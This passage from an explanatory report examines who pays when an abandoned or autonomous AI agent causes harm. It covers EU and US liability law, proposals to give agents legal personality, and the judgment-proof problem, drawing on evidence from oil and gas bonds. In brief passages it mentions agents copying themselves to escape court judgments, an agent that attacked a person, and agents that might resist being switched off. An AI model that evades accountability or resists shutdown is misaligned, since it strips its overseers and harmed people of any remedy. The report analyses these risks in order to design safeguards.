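Article 18 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to keep the system's technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name. Each member state must decide how the documents will remain available if the provider goes bankrupt or closes during that period. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the record-keeping duty along with the others for high-risk systems, so it will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

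These documents would show how a company designed and tested the system, but not what an agent did on the day it caused harm, which is in the logs. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires deployers, the Act's term for operators, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 26, which contains that duty, has no equivalent provision for a deployer that goes bankrupt. An agent that only checks prices would probably not count as high-risk anyway.

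The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. In October 2026, Jahangir discussed the resulting gaps in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who wants new rules. Stanciuc reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026) that the parliament's centrist parties disagree about bringing back the liability rules.

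### A model bill for catastrophic harm

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for US states. It would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so they would have to pay even if they had been careful. The bill applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run, a figure the institute put in brackets so that states can change it.

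| | Present US law | Model bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Anyone whose carelessness caused the harm, or the maker of a defective product if the court accepts that AI is a product | The developers that contributed to the model |
| What the victim must prove | Carelessness or a defect, and that it caused the harm | That the model caused the harm |
| Harm covered | No minimum, but financial loss alone is hard to recover | 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure |
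| "The agent acted on its own" | May help a defendant argue that the harm was unforeseeable | Not a defense |
| Open-weight models | Unsettled | Developer liable for reasonably foreseeable harm within five years of release |
| Operators and hosts | Liable if careless | Exempt under the bill, but still liable under other laws |

The institute compares developing such models to blasting or storing explosives, where US law already imposes strict liability because care can't remove the danger. In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), it adds that victims can't realistically prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. Its proposal would work well for a catastrophe caused by an orphaned agent, because victims wouldn't need to find the operator and could collect the full amount from any one of the developers responsible.

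The bill would not help the shopkeeper. It counts property damage over a year, so many small losses could add up, but reaching $1 billion would take 25,000 losses of $40,000, and lost sales may not count as property damage. The five-year limit for open-weight models is also awkward for agents that keep running, because it starts when the developer releases the model. If a company launches an agent four years after that date, the strict liability ends a year later, even if the agent is still running.

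The case against the bill is that it could make developers pay for an operator's neglect. A developer can't supervise every company that downloads its model, and under the bill it could seek a contribution only from other developers. Operators would remain liable under existing law, but that liability matters little once they have closed.

The institute's companion bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would define frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, which would remove one of the shopkeeper's difficulties. But the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, which uses similar thresholds, including $1 billion in damage, would limit liability for developers who show that they did not act intentionally or recklessly and that they published safety and transparency reports. OpenAI supported the Illinois bill, according to Tech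 Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

### Suing the agent itself

The Future of Life Institute's model bill states that an AI model is not a legal person, cannot own property and cannot be a party to a lawsuit. Leibo and colleagues argue for the opposite approach when no owner can be found. They consider it simpler, but insufficient, to require every agent to have a human or corporate sponsor, because sponsors can die or hide behind shell companies, which again leaves the victim with no one to hold responsible.

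Maritime law allows a claim against a ship itself, because the owner may be in another country or hard to identify, while the ship has to come into port. A court can have the ship arrested and, if the owner doesn't appear and pay, sell it or its cargo to pay the victim. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could similarly seize an agent's operating funds or order a halt to its software.

Qu and colleagues describe a limited legal personality, somewhat like a company's, that would serve the same purpose without giving the agent human rights. Victims could sue the agent, courts could fine it or order it to stop, and the law could require it to carry insurance or post a bond.

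The comparison with ships is weaker on the value of what a court can seize. A ship is expensive and can't copy itself, whereas a copy of an agent's software may have almost no resale value, leaving the victim only what is in the agent's wallet. The agent with $600 from the earlier example would pay the shopkeeper 1.5 cents for each dollar she lost. The surviving Spore.fun agent, with its $114,072, could have paid her in full, but only if somebody with the key obeyed the court's order, because an order can't move cryptocurrency by itself.

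Leibo and colleagues recognize that an agent could also escape a judgment by copying itself and obtaining new credentials. They compare this to a phoenix company, which closes to avoid its debts and reopens under another name. They propose compulsory registration, so that a court could take away an agent's registration and with it the right to do business. This would work only if hosts, payment companies and model developers refused to deal with unregistered agents.

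Researchers also disagree about whether agents should own property. Leibo and colleagues cite Salib and Goldstein's argument that an agent with property has something to lose, so the threat of a fine could deter it. Kolt warns that an agent designed to value its own money would have a conflict of interest with the person it works for, and that one designed to value its freedom might resist being switched off. A victim who only wants compensation doesn't need to settle this dispute, since a court can seize money whether or not the agent cares about losing it.

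The main objection to legal personality is that it could protect the people who deployed the agent. An operator could give its agent $600, collect the profits every week, and tell anyone harmed to sue the agent. Leibo and colleagues discuss a Roman precedent, the *peculium*, a separate fund that a slave owner provided so a slave could do business. The owner's liability was capped at the fund's value. They suggest a modern version in which agents have registered capital or insurance, but if the required amount is too small, the cap would protect the operator at the victim's expense.

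Qu and colleagues share this concern. They would let courts freeze or seize an agent's funds while keeping liability for anyone who materially helped deploy the agent or benefited from it, especially if that person left out required safeguards. This seems the better design, and it may not need legal personality, since a law could let courts seize a wallet without treating the agent as a person. It would help most against agents that earn well, because an agent running on the last months of a prepaid server has little for a court to take.

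## Why does liability fail to deter a firm that can go bankrupt?

The dissolved company in the shopkeeper's case caused $40,000 of harm and may pay none of it. Its owners could have foreseen this before they launched the agent, which gave them less reason to be careful. Economists call a firm judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed how this weakens the incentive to prevent harm. A person with $30,000 loses the same $30,000 whether an accident costs the victims $30,000 or $100,000, so the additional $70,000 of harm has no effect on how careful that person is.

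### A precaution that the firm skips

Suppose a start-up with $1 million in assets runs AI agents that have a 10% chance of doing $10 million of harm to strangers. Better monitoring would cost $300,000 and cut the chance to 5%. The expected harm, which is the probability multiplied by the size of the harm, would fall from $1 million to $500,000, so the monitoring would save society more than it costs.

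The start-up can't lose more than its $1 million. Monitoring would cost $300,000 and reduce its expected liability from $100,000 to $50,000, so a firm that cares only about profit won't pay for it.

In Shavell's model, the firm chooses the level of care that minimizes

$$x + p(x)\,\min(y, h)$$

where $x$ is the cost of care, $p(x)$ the probability of harm at that level of care, $y$ the firm's assets and $h$ the harm. Society would prefer the firm to minimize $x + p(x)h$. The two sums are the same for a firm that can pay for all the harm, and they move apart as its assets shrink. For a single yes-or-no precaution, the firm acts only if its assets are at least the cost divided by the reduction in probability:

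$$\frac{\$300{,}000}{0.10 - 0.05} = \$6\text{ million}$$

A firm with $7 million would therefore pay for the monitoring, even though it couldn't fully compensate the victims. But most precautions can be taken to a greater or lesser degree, and Shavell finds that in those cases a firm with more assets takes more care, until it has enough to pay for all the harm.

The start-up will also launch agents that it shouldn't. It profits if they earn more than its expected liability of $100,000, while strangers face an expected loss of $1 million. Even with the monitoring, the agents would cost society $800,000 ($300,000 for the monitoring and $500,000 in expected harm), so they are worth running only if they bring in more than that.

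These figures assume strict liability. Under negligence, a careful firm owes nothing. Monitoring would then cut the start-up's expected liability from 10% of its assets to zero, so $3 million at stake would be enough to make it monitor. Shavell concludes that the problem is less severe under negligence. But that depends on whether courts can tell careful firms from careless ones, which is harder once an operator's logs are gone.

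### Can a poor firm be too careful?

Shavell treats care as effort, such as paying attention while driving, which doesn't use up the money available to compensate victims. *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (Beard, 1990) instead assumes that firms pay for care in cash, and finds that a firm at risk of bankruptcy may take too little care or too much.

Miceli and Segerson (2002) explain why in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*. If an accident would take everything the firm has, the firm can't lose a dollar it has already spent on care. With a 5% chance of an accident, that dollar effectively costs the firm 95 cents. In the example above, this lowers the minimum assets at which the firm buys the monitoring from $6 million to $5.7 million, so the start-up with $1 million still doesn't buy it.

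The discount is much larger when an accident is likely. Suppose a firm with $9 million has a 60% chance of causing $10 million of harm and can reduce it to 50% for $1.2 million. The precaution reduces expected harm by only $1 million, so it isn't worth its cost to society. The firm still takes it, because doing so lowers its own expected loss from $5.4 million to $5.1 million (the $1.2 million it spends plus a 50% chance of losing the remaining $7.8 million).

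Few firms operate with a 60% chance of disaster. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that Beard's effect does little to offset the judgment-proof problem for rare catastrophes. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, find that injurers take excessive care only with precautions that make an accident less likely, not ones that only make it smaller. A cap on an agent's spending would mostly make an accident smaller.

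### Required assets and required insurance

A judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy liability insurance. If an insurer charged the start-up its expected loss, full coverage without monitoring would cost $1 million. Nine-tenths of that would cover harm beyond the start-up's own assets, which the start-up would not have to pay for without insurance. A government that wants such firms to carry insurance therefore has to require it. Alternatively, it can require them to have a minimum level of assets.

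In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) compared the two policies. If a government let only firms with at least $6 million run these agents, every qualifying firm would buy the monitoring. But the rule would also exclude a start-up with $1 million whose agents would earn $2 million, far more than the $800,000 they would cost society if monitored. Shavell finds that the best asset requirement is always lower than the possible harm. A firm with assets just short of the harm behaves almost as well as one that could pay in full, so excluding it would bring little benefit and would forgo what its agents could earn.

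Insurance lets the start-up stay in business. If the insurer can see whether the start-up monitors its agents, it will charge $500,000 with monitoring and $1 million without. Monitoring costs $300,000 and cuts the premium by $500,000, so the start-up buys it. The start-up then pays the full $800,000 cost of its agents, including monitoring and insurance, and will run them only if they earn more than that. Shavell proves that when insurers can observe care, the best insurance requirement always does better than the best asset requirement.

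If the insurer can't see what the start-up does, insurance can be worse than no insurance. The premium is the same whether or not the firm is careful, and a fully insured firm loses nothing when its agents cause harm. Even partial coverage can reduce care, because the premium uses up money that the firm would otherwise have at risk. In Shavell's example, someone with $200,000 who pays a $30,000 premium has only $170,000 left to lose. An asset requirement doesn't have this drawback, but either an asset requirement or an insurance requirement may be better in these conditions.

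The choice for AI agents therefore depends on what an insurer can check. An insurer could probably verify that an agent's credentials expire after 90 days, or that somebody outside the company can switch the agent off, but it would struggle to verify that an employee reads the agent's output every week. Shavell made a similar distinction in 1986 between safety devices, which an insurer can inspect cheaply, and behavior such as how well a utility trains the operators of a nuclear plant.

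Some firms with good prospects may be unable to afford the premium before they earn anything. Shavell considers this less of a problem for companies than for individuals, provided that companies can borrow against expected profits. A start-up with a new kind of agent and no sales record may struggle to get such a loan.

Shavell's other remedies include safety regulation and making a parent company, contractor or lender share the liability. Regulation could force the start-up to buy the monitoring, but it would not charge the start-up for the remaining $500,000 of expected harm. The start-up would therefore still launch agents that cost society more than they earn.

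### What happened when Texas required bonds

The best evidence that such requirements change behavior comes from Texas oil and gas. Texas had required bonds from only some operators since 1991. In June 2001, the state legislature passed a law requiring all operators to post a bond or an equivalent guarantee. A surety bond is a third party's promise to pay up to a fixed sum if the firm fails to meet its obligations, and the firm pays a yearly premium for it. Under Section 91.104 of the Texas Natural Resources Code, operators can instead provide a letter of credit or a cash deposit.

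Premiums depended on a driller's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). If small firms had been taking risks they couldn't pay for, the new rule should have changed their behavior more than that of large firms. Boomhower tested this with state records in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019).

The Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas in Texas, phased the rule in between March 2002 and February 2003. Each firm had to comply when it next renewed its annual license. The commission had set each firm's renewal month long before, so firms couldn't choose when to comply, and Boomhower's *Online Appendix* shows that firms with different renewal months were similar in output and in the number of leases they operated. (A lease is the right to drill on a piece of land and may have several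 wells.) Boomhower could therefore compare firms that already had bonds with firms that didn't yet need them, in the same month and at the same oil price.

The data cover 10,489 operators. Before the rule, four-fifths of producers had annual revenue below about $1.05 million in 2010 dollars, and the smallest fifth had less than $27,000. Small firms mostly operated leases that produced little.

| Outcome | Smaller firms | Largest fifth of firms |
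|---|---|---|
| Share of firms leaving the industry, in the year before the phase-in and during it | 16.5% → 28.3% (smallest fifth) | 7.0% → 7.1% |
| Share of leases passing to another operator, in adjacent years and during the phase-in | 9.0% → 15.6% (smallest three-fifths) | 8.9% → 8.6% |
| Orphan wells per 100 leases among firms that left, before and after the phase-in | 8.9 → 2.9 (smallest four-fifths) | 1.7 → 1.0 |

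Across all sizes, 14.9% of firms left during the phase-in, compared with 9.2% the year before. The rate then fell to 5.5%, lower than in any of the four years before the rule, perhaps because the weakest firms had already left.

Oil and gas output fell by about 5% among the smallest four-fifths of firms when they became bonded. Boomhower ran the same test on license renewals in the three years before and the three years after, and found no measurable drop. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records, and the rest came from costly wells that may have done more harm than good. Small firms handed over leases mainly in the two months before their renewal date and the renewal month itself. This timing is strong evidence that the bond was the reason.

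Firms leaving the industry left behind about 16 orphan wells a month before the phase-in and about 3 a month after it. Boomhower estimates the damage from one orphan well at $119,900, of which $109,000 is the risk to groundwater. On that estimate, 13 fewer orphan wells a month would avoid nearly $19 million of damage a year. Boomhower warns that the figure per well rests on strong assumptions. For example, the groundwater part relies on a survey of what Texas households would pay to prevent contamination.

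Pollution during production fell too. Violations of the state's water-protection rules per lease fell by about 25% overall and by 33% among the smallest 80% of firms. They did not change meaningfully among large drillers, according to the American Economic Association's summary. Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well) fell by 69% per active drilling rig.

A national event, such as a shift in energy markets, could have caused some of these changes, so Boomhower compared Texas with Louisiana, which has a similar industry and did not introduce the rule. The results for exits and orphan wells were almost the same. The estimated fall in blowouts shrank to 51%, and the estimate for production became too imprecise to be useful, ranging from a 17% fall to a 3% rise.

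### What the Texas study leaves open

Violations fell both because some small drillers became more careful and because many of those with the worst records left, and the two effects are hard to separate. Both help people who live near wells. But the difference matters for AI agents, because a rule that works mainly by driving out small firms would be harmful in an industry where many useful products come from start-ups.

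The evidence on blowouts is weaker than the evidence on exits. About half of the blowout records have no permit number to link them to a firm, so Boomhower used statewide totals and couldn't compare small firms with large ones. The estimate also compares blowouts before and after June 2001, when the law passed, although no firm had to comply until nine months later. Some firms may have prepared early, but such a large fall probably had other causes too.

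The count of orphan wells comes from a 2014 list that omits wells the state had already plugged. This would bias the comparison only if the state had been more likely to plug wells abandoned before the rule change than those abandoned after it, or the reverse, and Boomhower sees no reason to suspect that. A fall in orphan wells also doesn't show whether the bonds were large enough to cover the cost of plugging those that remained.

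Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman find in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-revenue US wells are especially likely to pass to lower-revenue firms, and that transferred wells are less likely to be plugged.

An AI operator could also ignore a similar rule more easily than a Texas driller could. Every driller needed an annual license, and a well can't move to another state, whereas an AI operator generally needs no license and can rent a server abroad.

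### Which AI operators fit the model?

A hobbyist running an agent from a home computer has little to lose compared with the harm the agent could do, but many useful precautions are cheap. Suppose setting an automatic shut-off date takes $50 worth of effort. If it reduces the chance of serious harm by five percentage points, it is worthwhile for anyone with at least $1,000 at stake. If it reduces the chance by only 0.05 points, the hobbyist would need at least $100,000 at stake. The model therefore predicts that hobbyists will take cheap precautions against common accidents but neglect precautions against rare ones.

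An operator who is hard to trace, such as the one behind the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, has even less at stake. If victims have a one-in-ten chance of finding an operator who has $20,000, that operator has the same reason to be careful as a traceable one with $2,000. Even a rich operator can therefore be as hard to deter as one who can't pay damages, if victims are unlikely to find them.

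Start-ups fit the model best. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes AI legal services as a classic case, since early-stage companies with limited funds often provide them. But the people harmed there are mostly the company's own customers. Shavell argues that requiring assets or insurance tends to be undesirable when customers bear the harm, because they will pay less for a service they think is risky. That depends on customers being able to judge the risk, which is hard with legal advice. The argument also doesn't apply to people who aren't customers, such as the shopkeeper.

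Start-ups also fail often, and an agent can cause harm after its operator has closed. A start-up with $5 million today and a 50% chance of closing before the harm occurs has, on average, only $2.5 million at stake. Liability is weakest just before an agent is orphaned, because owners who have decided to close a start-up have little financial reason to pay someone to find and shut down its agents. Their remaining financial risk is that claimants will recover money the company paid out to its owners.

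The model doesn't explain well why a large, solvent company would forget about an agent. Such a company could pay for almost any harm the agent is likely to do, so it already has a financial reason to keep track of the agent. Yet the Cloud Security Alliance's survey suggests that many such companies lose track of their agents. More likely, nobody in the company is responsible for old agents, or managers don't expect victims to win in court. Requiring the company to hold more assets wouldn't fix either problem.

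The largest AI laboratories are judgment-proof only for catastrophes. Trout, who makes this point about large firms in general, works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has an interest in the case for insurance. A laboratory that could pay $10 billion has every reason to prevent $100 million of harm, but it would lose only a fifth of what a $50 billion disaster would cost. Some AI companies already treat ordinary claims as a business risk. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) quotes a developer of AI agents warning investors that it may face claims for its agents' autonomous actions "even where the customer configured, deployed, or supervised the agent".

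A rich company can also reduce what it has at stake. Miceli and Segerson note that firms may be able to use their corporate structure to shield their assets from liability. If a laboratory ran its agents through a subsidiary with $1 million, the subsidiary would have no more to lose than the start-up, and limited liability would normally protect the laboratory itself.

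## Have clean-up bonds in oil, gas and mining covered the bill?

Bonds have usually covered only a small part of the bill. In the year to June 2023, Colorado spent $10.2 million on abandoned wells and other abandoned oil and gas sites. Only $274,772 of that, less than 3%, came from the operators' bonds, according to the *Orphaned Well Program FY2023 Annual Report* (2023) from the state's oil and gas regulator, the Energy and Carbon Management Commission.

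Texas's bonding rule pushed weak firms out of the industry and reduced the number of new orphan wells. But some firms will fail under any rule, and when they do, the amount of money the bond provides is what matters.

### From permit to release

A company that wants to drill in Colorado registers with ECMC, applies for its permits, files a financial assurance plan and then provides the bond or cash, according to ECMC's *The Outcomes of More Stringent and Strengthened Energy Regulations* (2026). Federal law also requires a bond before a company disturbs the surface of public land.

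The amount of a clean-up bond should depend on the estimated cost of the work. ECMC estimates that plugging alone costs $20,000 to $140,000 a well. A good estimate uses the price an outside contractor would charge the government, because a bankrupt company's crews and machines won't be available. The regulator should repeat the estimate every few years, since wages rise, the company drills more wells, and old equipment turns out to have leaked.

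When production ends, the company plugs the well, removes its equipment, cleans up any contamination and restores the land. The regulator then releases the bond. If the company doesn't do the work, the regulator claims the bond and hires somebody else. According to ECMC's *Fiscal Year 2024 Orphaned Well Program Annual Report*, Colorado reserves that money for the sites the bond covered. Except in emergencies, it spends the bond money before any of the orphaned well program's own budget.

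Under US coal law, regulators return a clean-up bond in stages. They can return up to 60% once the company has refilled and regraded the mine. Until new vegetation has lasted five years, or ten in dry regions, they keep enough of the rest to pay for replanting the site. The company therefore still has money at stake during the slowest part of the work.

### What stands behind the promise

| Type | Who pays if the firm fails | Cost to the firm | Main weakness |
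|---|---|---|---|
| Cash deposit | The regulator already has the money | The full amount, locked up for years | Hard for firms that are short of cash |
| Letter of credit | A bank | A yearly fee and less room to borrow | The bank may refuse to renew it |
| Surety bond | An insurer | A yearly premium, and often collateral | The insurer may refuse to renew it, or fail |
| Trust fund | The fund, up to what the firm has paid in | Regular payments | The firm may fail before the fund is full |
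| Self-bond | Nobody else | Almost nothing | The promise fails along with the firm |

A blanket bond can take any of these forms. It uses a single sum to cover many sites, such as all of a company's wells in one state.

COGCC, as ECMC was called until 2023, preferred cash and surety bonds. For a healthy firm, a surety bond is much cheaper than a cash deposit. At a 2% annual premium, a $71,000 bond costs $1,420 a year, while a cash deposit takes the whole $71,000 out of the business.

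A surety bond also differs from ordinary insurance because the insurer can demand that the firm repay whatever it pays out. The insurer therefore studies the firm's accounts as a lender would, and may ask a weak firm for collateral close to the full value of the bond or turn it away. This screening helps explain how a bond too small to pay for the clean-up can still change which firms stay in an industry.

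### One bond for a hundred wells

From 1951 until 2024, a company could cover all its wells on federal land in one state with a $25,000 bond. The minimum for a single lease was $10,000, and a $150,000 bond covered all of a company's wells on federal land nationwide.

*Decommissioning Orphaned and Abandoned Oil and Gas Wells* (Raimi, Krupnick and colleagues, 2021) measured clean-up costs using records of up to 19,500 wells. The median was about $20,000 for plugging alone and $76,000 for plugging and restoring the surface. A $25,000 bond would therefore cover plugging one typical well, or a third of the cost of both plugging and restoration. If the same bond covers ten wells, it provides $2,500 a well, about 3% of the median cost of plugging and restoration. If it covers 100 wells, it provides $250 a well, or 0.3%.

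A bond of $B$ that covers $n$ wells, each costing $c$ to clean up, pays for this share of the bill:

$$\frac{B}{nc}$$

When a single fixed bond covers all of a company's wells, each new well lowers the share of the clean-up bill that the bond would pay, because the company doesn't have to add to it. A single fixed bond for all of a company's AI agents would have the same flaw, and starting another agent is much easier than drilling another well.

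*Modernized Oil and Gas Bonding Protects American Taxpayers* (2026), by Taxpayers for Common Sense, has enough detail to apply this to real bonds. The group, a budget watchdog that wants higher bonds, uses the government's average clean-up cost of $71,000 a well and federal data on how many wells each bond covers.

| Bond | Wells covered | Clean-up cost | Share paid by the old minimum | Share paid by the 2024 minimum |
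|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single lease, median | 1 | $71,000 | 14% | All |
| Single lease, average | 14 | $994,000 | 1% | 15% |
| Whole state, median | 7 | $497,000 | 5% | All |
| Whole state, average | 66 | $4,686,000 | 0.5% | 11% |

The averages are much higher than the medians because a few companies have very large numbers of wells. The 2024 minimum for a statewide bond, $500,000, is almost exactly the median company's clean-up bill, but it leaves most of the bill uncovered for a company with 66 wells.

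Inflation is much of the reason the old bond amounts fall short. The $25,000 set in 1951 would be about $310,000 in 2025 dollars. Wells also became deeper, from an average of about 3,700 feet in 1950 to more than 6,000 in 2008. Raimi and colleagues found that every additional 1,000 feet raises the clean-up cost by about 20%, so the greater depth alone would raise it by roughly half.

### The federal rule of 2024

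The Bureau of Land Management (BLM) oversees about 91,000 oil and gas wells on federal leases. In 2019, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported that BLM's bonds averaged $2,122 a well. GAO put the usual cost of reclaiming a well at $20,000 to $145,000, so the bonds would have covered about 1.5% to 11% of the cost.

BLM could set any bond above the minimum, and was required to if the operator had previously failed to reclaim a well. But Taxpayers for Common Sense notes that GAO found 82% of the bonds were at the minimum.

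The 2024 rule raised the minimum bond to $150,000 for a single lease and $500,000 for all of an operator's leases in a state, and it abolished nationwide bonds. The $150,000 minimum is the same however many wells are on the lease, and it would pay to clean up two wells at BLM's average cost.

New leases had to meet the higher amounts from June 2024, and older bonds got more time. Bureau of Land Management documents describe a rule to postpone the deadline for old statewide bonds from June 2026 to June 2027, although in July 2026 Taxpayers for Common Sense still gave the deadline as June 2026.

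Many of those bonds may never have to rise. In June 2026, the Bureau of Land Management's *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026) proposed returning to the previous minimums of $10,000 per lease or $25,000 per state, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the federal government. The bureau was also considering bringing back nationwide bonds. Comments closed on August 24, and the 2024 minimums stay in force unless a final rule replaces them.

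BLM argues that high bonds tie up capital and so reduce drilling, and that it can raise individual bonds when it reviews them. Under its current policy, it scores operators by risk, sets deadlines for fixing inadequate bonds, and requires a bond for the full clean-up cost if more than half of an operator's wells are idle. This is better than the system GAO examined. But BLM had the power to raise individual bonds for decades and seldom used it, so with a low minimum the outcome would again depend on how diligently its staff carry out the reviews.

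Taxpayers for Common Sense estimates that the rollback would leave $6.2 billion of future clean-up costs not covered by bonds. That would be the gap if every operator abandoned every producing well, so the likely cost to the public is far lower. Groetzinger (2026), in *Commenters overwhelmingly oppose BLM's rollback of oil and gas rule*, counted 15,822 public comments, 99.5% of them against the proposal. Her employer, the Center for Western Priorities, campaigns on the issue, and people who send in comments are rarely a fair sample of the public.

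### Colorado's reform

Colorado had 994 orphan wells in November 2026, and operators may soon abandon another 1,200, according to Jaffe's *Colorado losing ground in fight to clean up* (2026). These figures follow a reform that its supporters held up as a national model.

For years, Colorado accepted blanket bonds worth as little as $600 a site, according to *Why Colorado's Celebrated Oil Well Cleanup Reforms Face a $3 Billion Shortfall* (2024), published by DeSmog with the Guardian. When Omimex Petroleum abandoned 339 wells, the state regulator, ECMC, seized $205,000 in bonds, or about $605 a well, as Jaffe reported at the time. ECMC estimated that plugging a well costs $10,000 to $40,000 and cleaning up the site another $100,000. Even at the low end of that estimate, all 339 wells would cost about $37 million, and the bonds would cover about half of one percent of that.

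In 2019, the legislature passed a law, SB-181, that required companies to show they could pay for all their obligations. ECMC's first draft of the new rules put a large bond on every well and could have raised $3 billion. The industry fought it. The rules that ECMC adopted in 2022 instead set the amount mainly by how much a company's wells produce:

- Companies with productive wells pay between $1,500 and $18,000 a well.
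- Companies with poor wells owe the full cost of closing them, but can pay it in yearly installments over 10 or 20 years.
- Publicly traded companies with high production can post a single $40 million bond.

The state held $243 million in April 2022, the last month of the old rules, but only $203 million by June 2024. Carbon Tracker, a think tank that studies energy finance, had initially expected the reform to produce $1.8 billion.

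The discount for productive wells explains part of this. It reflects a difference in risk, but production falls as a well ages, and a company that can afford the clean-up today may not be able to when the work is due. Installments are also risky. A company that owes $140,000 for a well over 20 years pays $7,000 a year, so if it fails after five years, the state has only $35,000.

The reform had the least effect on the firms most likely to fail. In the year to June 2024, operators abandoned 576 wells, 551 of which belonged to Omimex and WME Yates. Neither company had complied with the new rules, according to the Center for Western Priorities' *Orphaned wells in Colorado doubled over past year* (2024). A third company, K.P. Kauffman, couldn't produce a plan that ECMC would accept for its more than 1,000 sites, so ECMC ordered it to post about $133 million over ten years. The company, which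 had already said it couldn't afford a $2 million fine, sued.

DeSmog's 2024 article reports Carbon Tracker's estimate that 27,000 old wells in Colorado would earn about $1 billion more in their lifetimes but cost $4 billion to $5 billion to close, a shortfall of about $3 billion to $4 billion. No bonding rule can collect that shortfall from the wells, because they will never earn it. The money would have to come from the owners' other business, other companies or the public.

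DeSmog's *Colorado Gave $1.3 Billion Carve-out to Oil Companies* (June 2026), another investigation with the Guardian, revealed a different gap involving Chevron, Oxy and Civitas, the state's three largest producers. The 2022 rules apply to "every Well", and a plugged well still needs cleaning up. But at a meeting in August 2022, ECMC staff told companies to leave plugged wells out of their bond calculations. The three companies had 14,611 wells with unfinished clean-up and no bond. Leaving these out reduced the number of wells the companies had to cover. It also raised their average production per well, which qualified them for lower bond rates.

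The three companies have posted $146 million under the new rules. DeSmog calculates that they could have owed more than $1.3 billion if ECMC had counted every well. That estimate depends on the reporters' reading of the rules, and ECMC waives bonds for about 4,000 of the wells in return for prompt plugging. ECMC replied that no state makes operators pay for every possible clean-up in advance and that its system is based on risk. Chevron denied avoiding its responsibilities.

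These companies can afford the work, so the public is much less likely to pay for cleaning up their wells than for Omimex's. The missing bonds matter more for how quickly the work gets done than for who pays. A company with $100,000 at stake on a site has a reason to finish cleaning it up, and at the present pace the three companies will need decades to clear their backlog.

ECMC had planned to catch the missing wells later, in a yearly review of each company's bond, but after three years it hadn't completed a single review. Between 2021 and 2024, it also signed off more than 200 clean-up projects as finished after contractors for the three companies had submitted falsified test results. In one case, they had lowered a benzene reading by 99.995%. ECMC learned of the fraud only because a lawyer for one of the contractors came forward. Weeks after the investigation appeared, the state announced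 that ECMC's director would step down, according to DeSmog's *Colorado Cut $11.4 Million in Penalties for Oil Firms* (2026).

### Coal companies that guaranteed themselves

Large US coal companies often posted no outside guarantee. The Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 lets regulators accept a self-bond from a company that passes a test of financial strength, such as a high credit rating or low debts relative to its net worth. The test uses the company's recent accounts, though the clean-up may be decades away. Companies could also choose which accounts to show, and Peabody Energy qualified through a subsidiary whose finances looked stronger than its own.

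Then coal prices fell. Alpha Natural Resources filed for bankruptcy in August 2015, Arch Coal in January 2016 and Peabody in April 2016. More than $2 billion in self-bonds now depended on the promises of these bankrupt companies.

Wyoming had accepted $411 million in self-bonds from Alpha and about $486 million from Arch. In the bankruptcy cases, it settled for priority claims of $61 million against Alpha and $75 million against Arch, each about 15% of the bonded amount. These claims rank ahead of those of most other creditors. The state could have demanded full replacement bonds at once and closed the mines if the companies didn't provide them. But closing the mines would have put thousands of people out of work and ended the income that could help pay for clean-up.

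The public didn't have to pay to clean up these mines. The mines kept producing, and Arch and Peabody replaced their self-bonds with surety bonds and other outside guarantees when they left bankruptcy. Wyoming was lucky that its mines were still worth running. If they had closed for good, the state would have had little more than its priority claims. In 2018, GAO recommended that Congress consider abolishing self-bonds.

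### A bond that paid, and insurers that might not

Surety bonds have paid for large clean-ups. Pegasus Gold, which ran the Zortman and Landusky gold mines in Montana, went bankrupt in 1998. Its insurers provided about $30 million under the bonds, and the government used the money to reshape and cover most of the damaged land.

The bonds worked less well for water treatment. Rock at the mines produces acid that will contaminate streams indefinitely unless someone keeps treating it. The money set aside for treatment was too little, and public money has made up the difference. A bond is much harder to size for a duty with no foreseeable end than for a finite job, such as moving a known amount of earth. A trust fund that pays out of its investment returns is probably a better tool for an open-ended duty.

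Even a bond for the right amount may not cover the clean-up if the insurer fails. Frontier Insurance, a New York company that had written many coal bonds, became insolvent in 2001. States then held bonds it couldn't pay, and mine owners had to find another insurer when few wanted the business.

The risk grows when one insurer writes most of the bonds. In 2021, West Virginia's legislative auditor reported that Indemnity National had written about two-thirds of the state's coal reclamation bonds. For example, an insurer with $100 million in capital and $600 million in coal bonds can pay if mines with a tenth of the bonds fail, since the claims would be at most $60 million. If a quarter fail, the claims could reach $150 million, more than its capital. Insurers normally rely on their customers failing at different times, but a fall in the price of coal hurts every mine at once. Reinsurance and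 collateral from the mine owners reduce the danger, though collateral made up of a coal company's own assets loses value in the same slump.

A state could limit how much of its bonding comes from any one insurer. But bonding usually becomes concentrated because other insurers have left, so a strict limit might leave some mines with no bond.

### Why the amounts stay low

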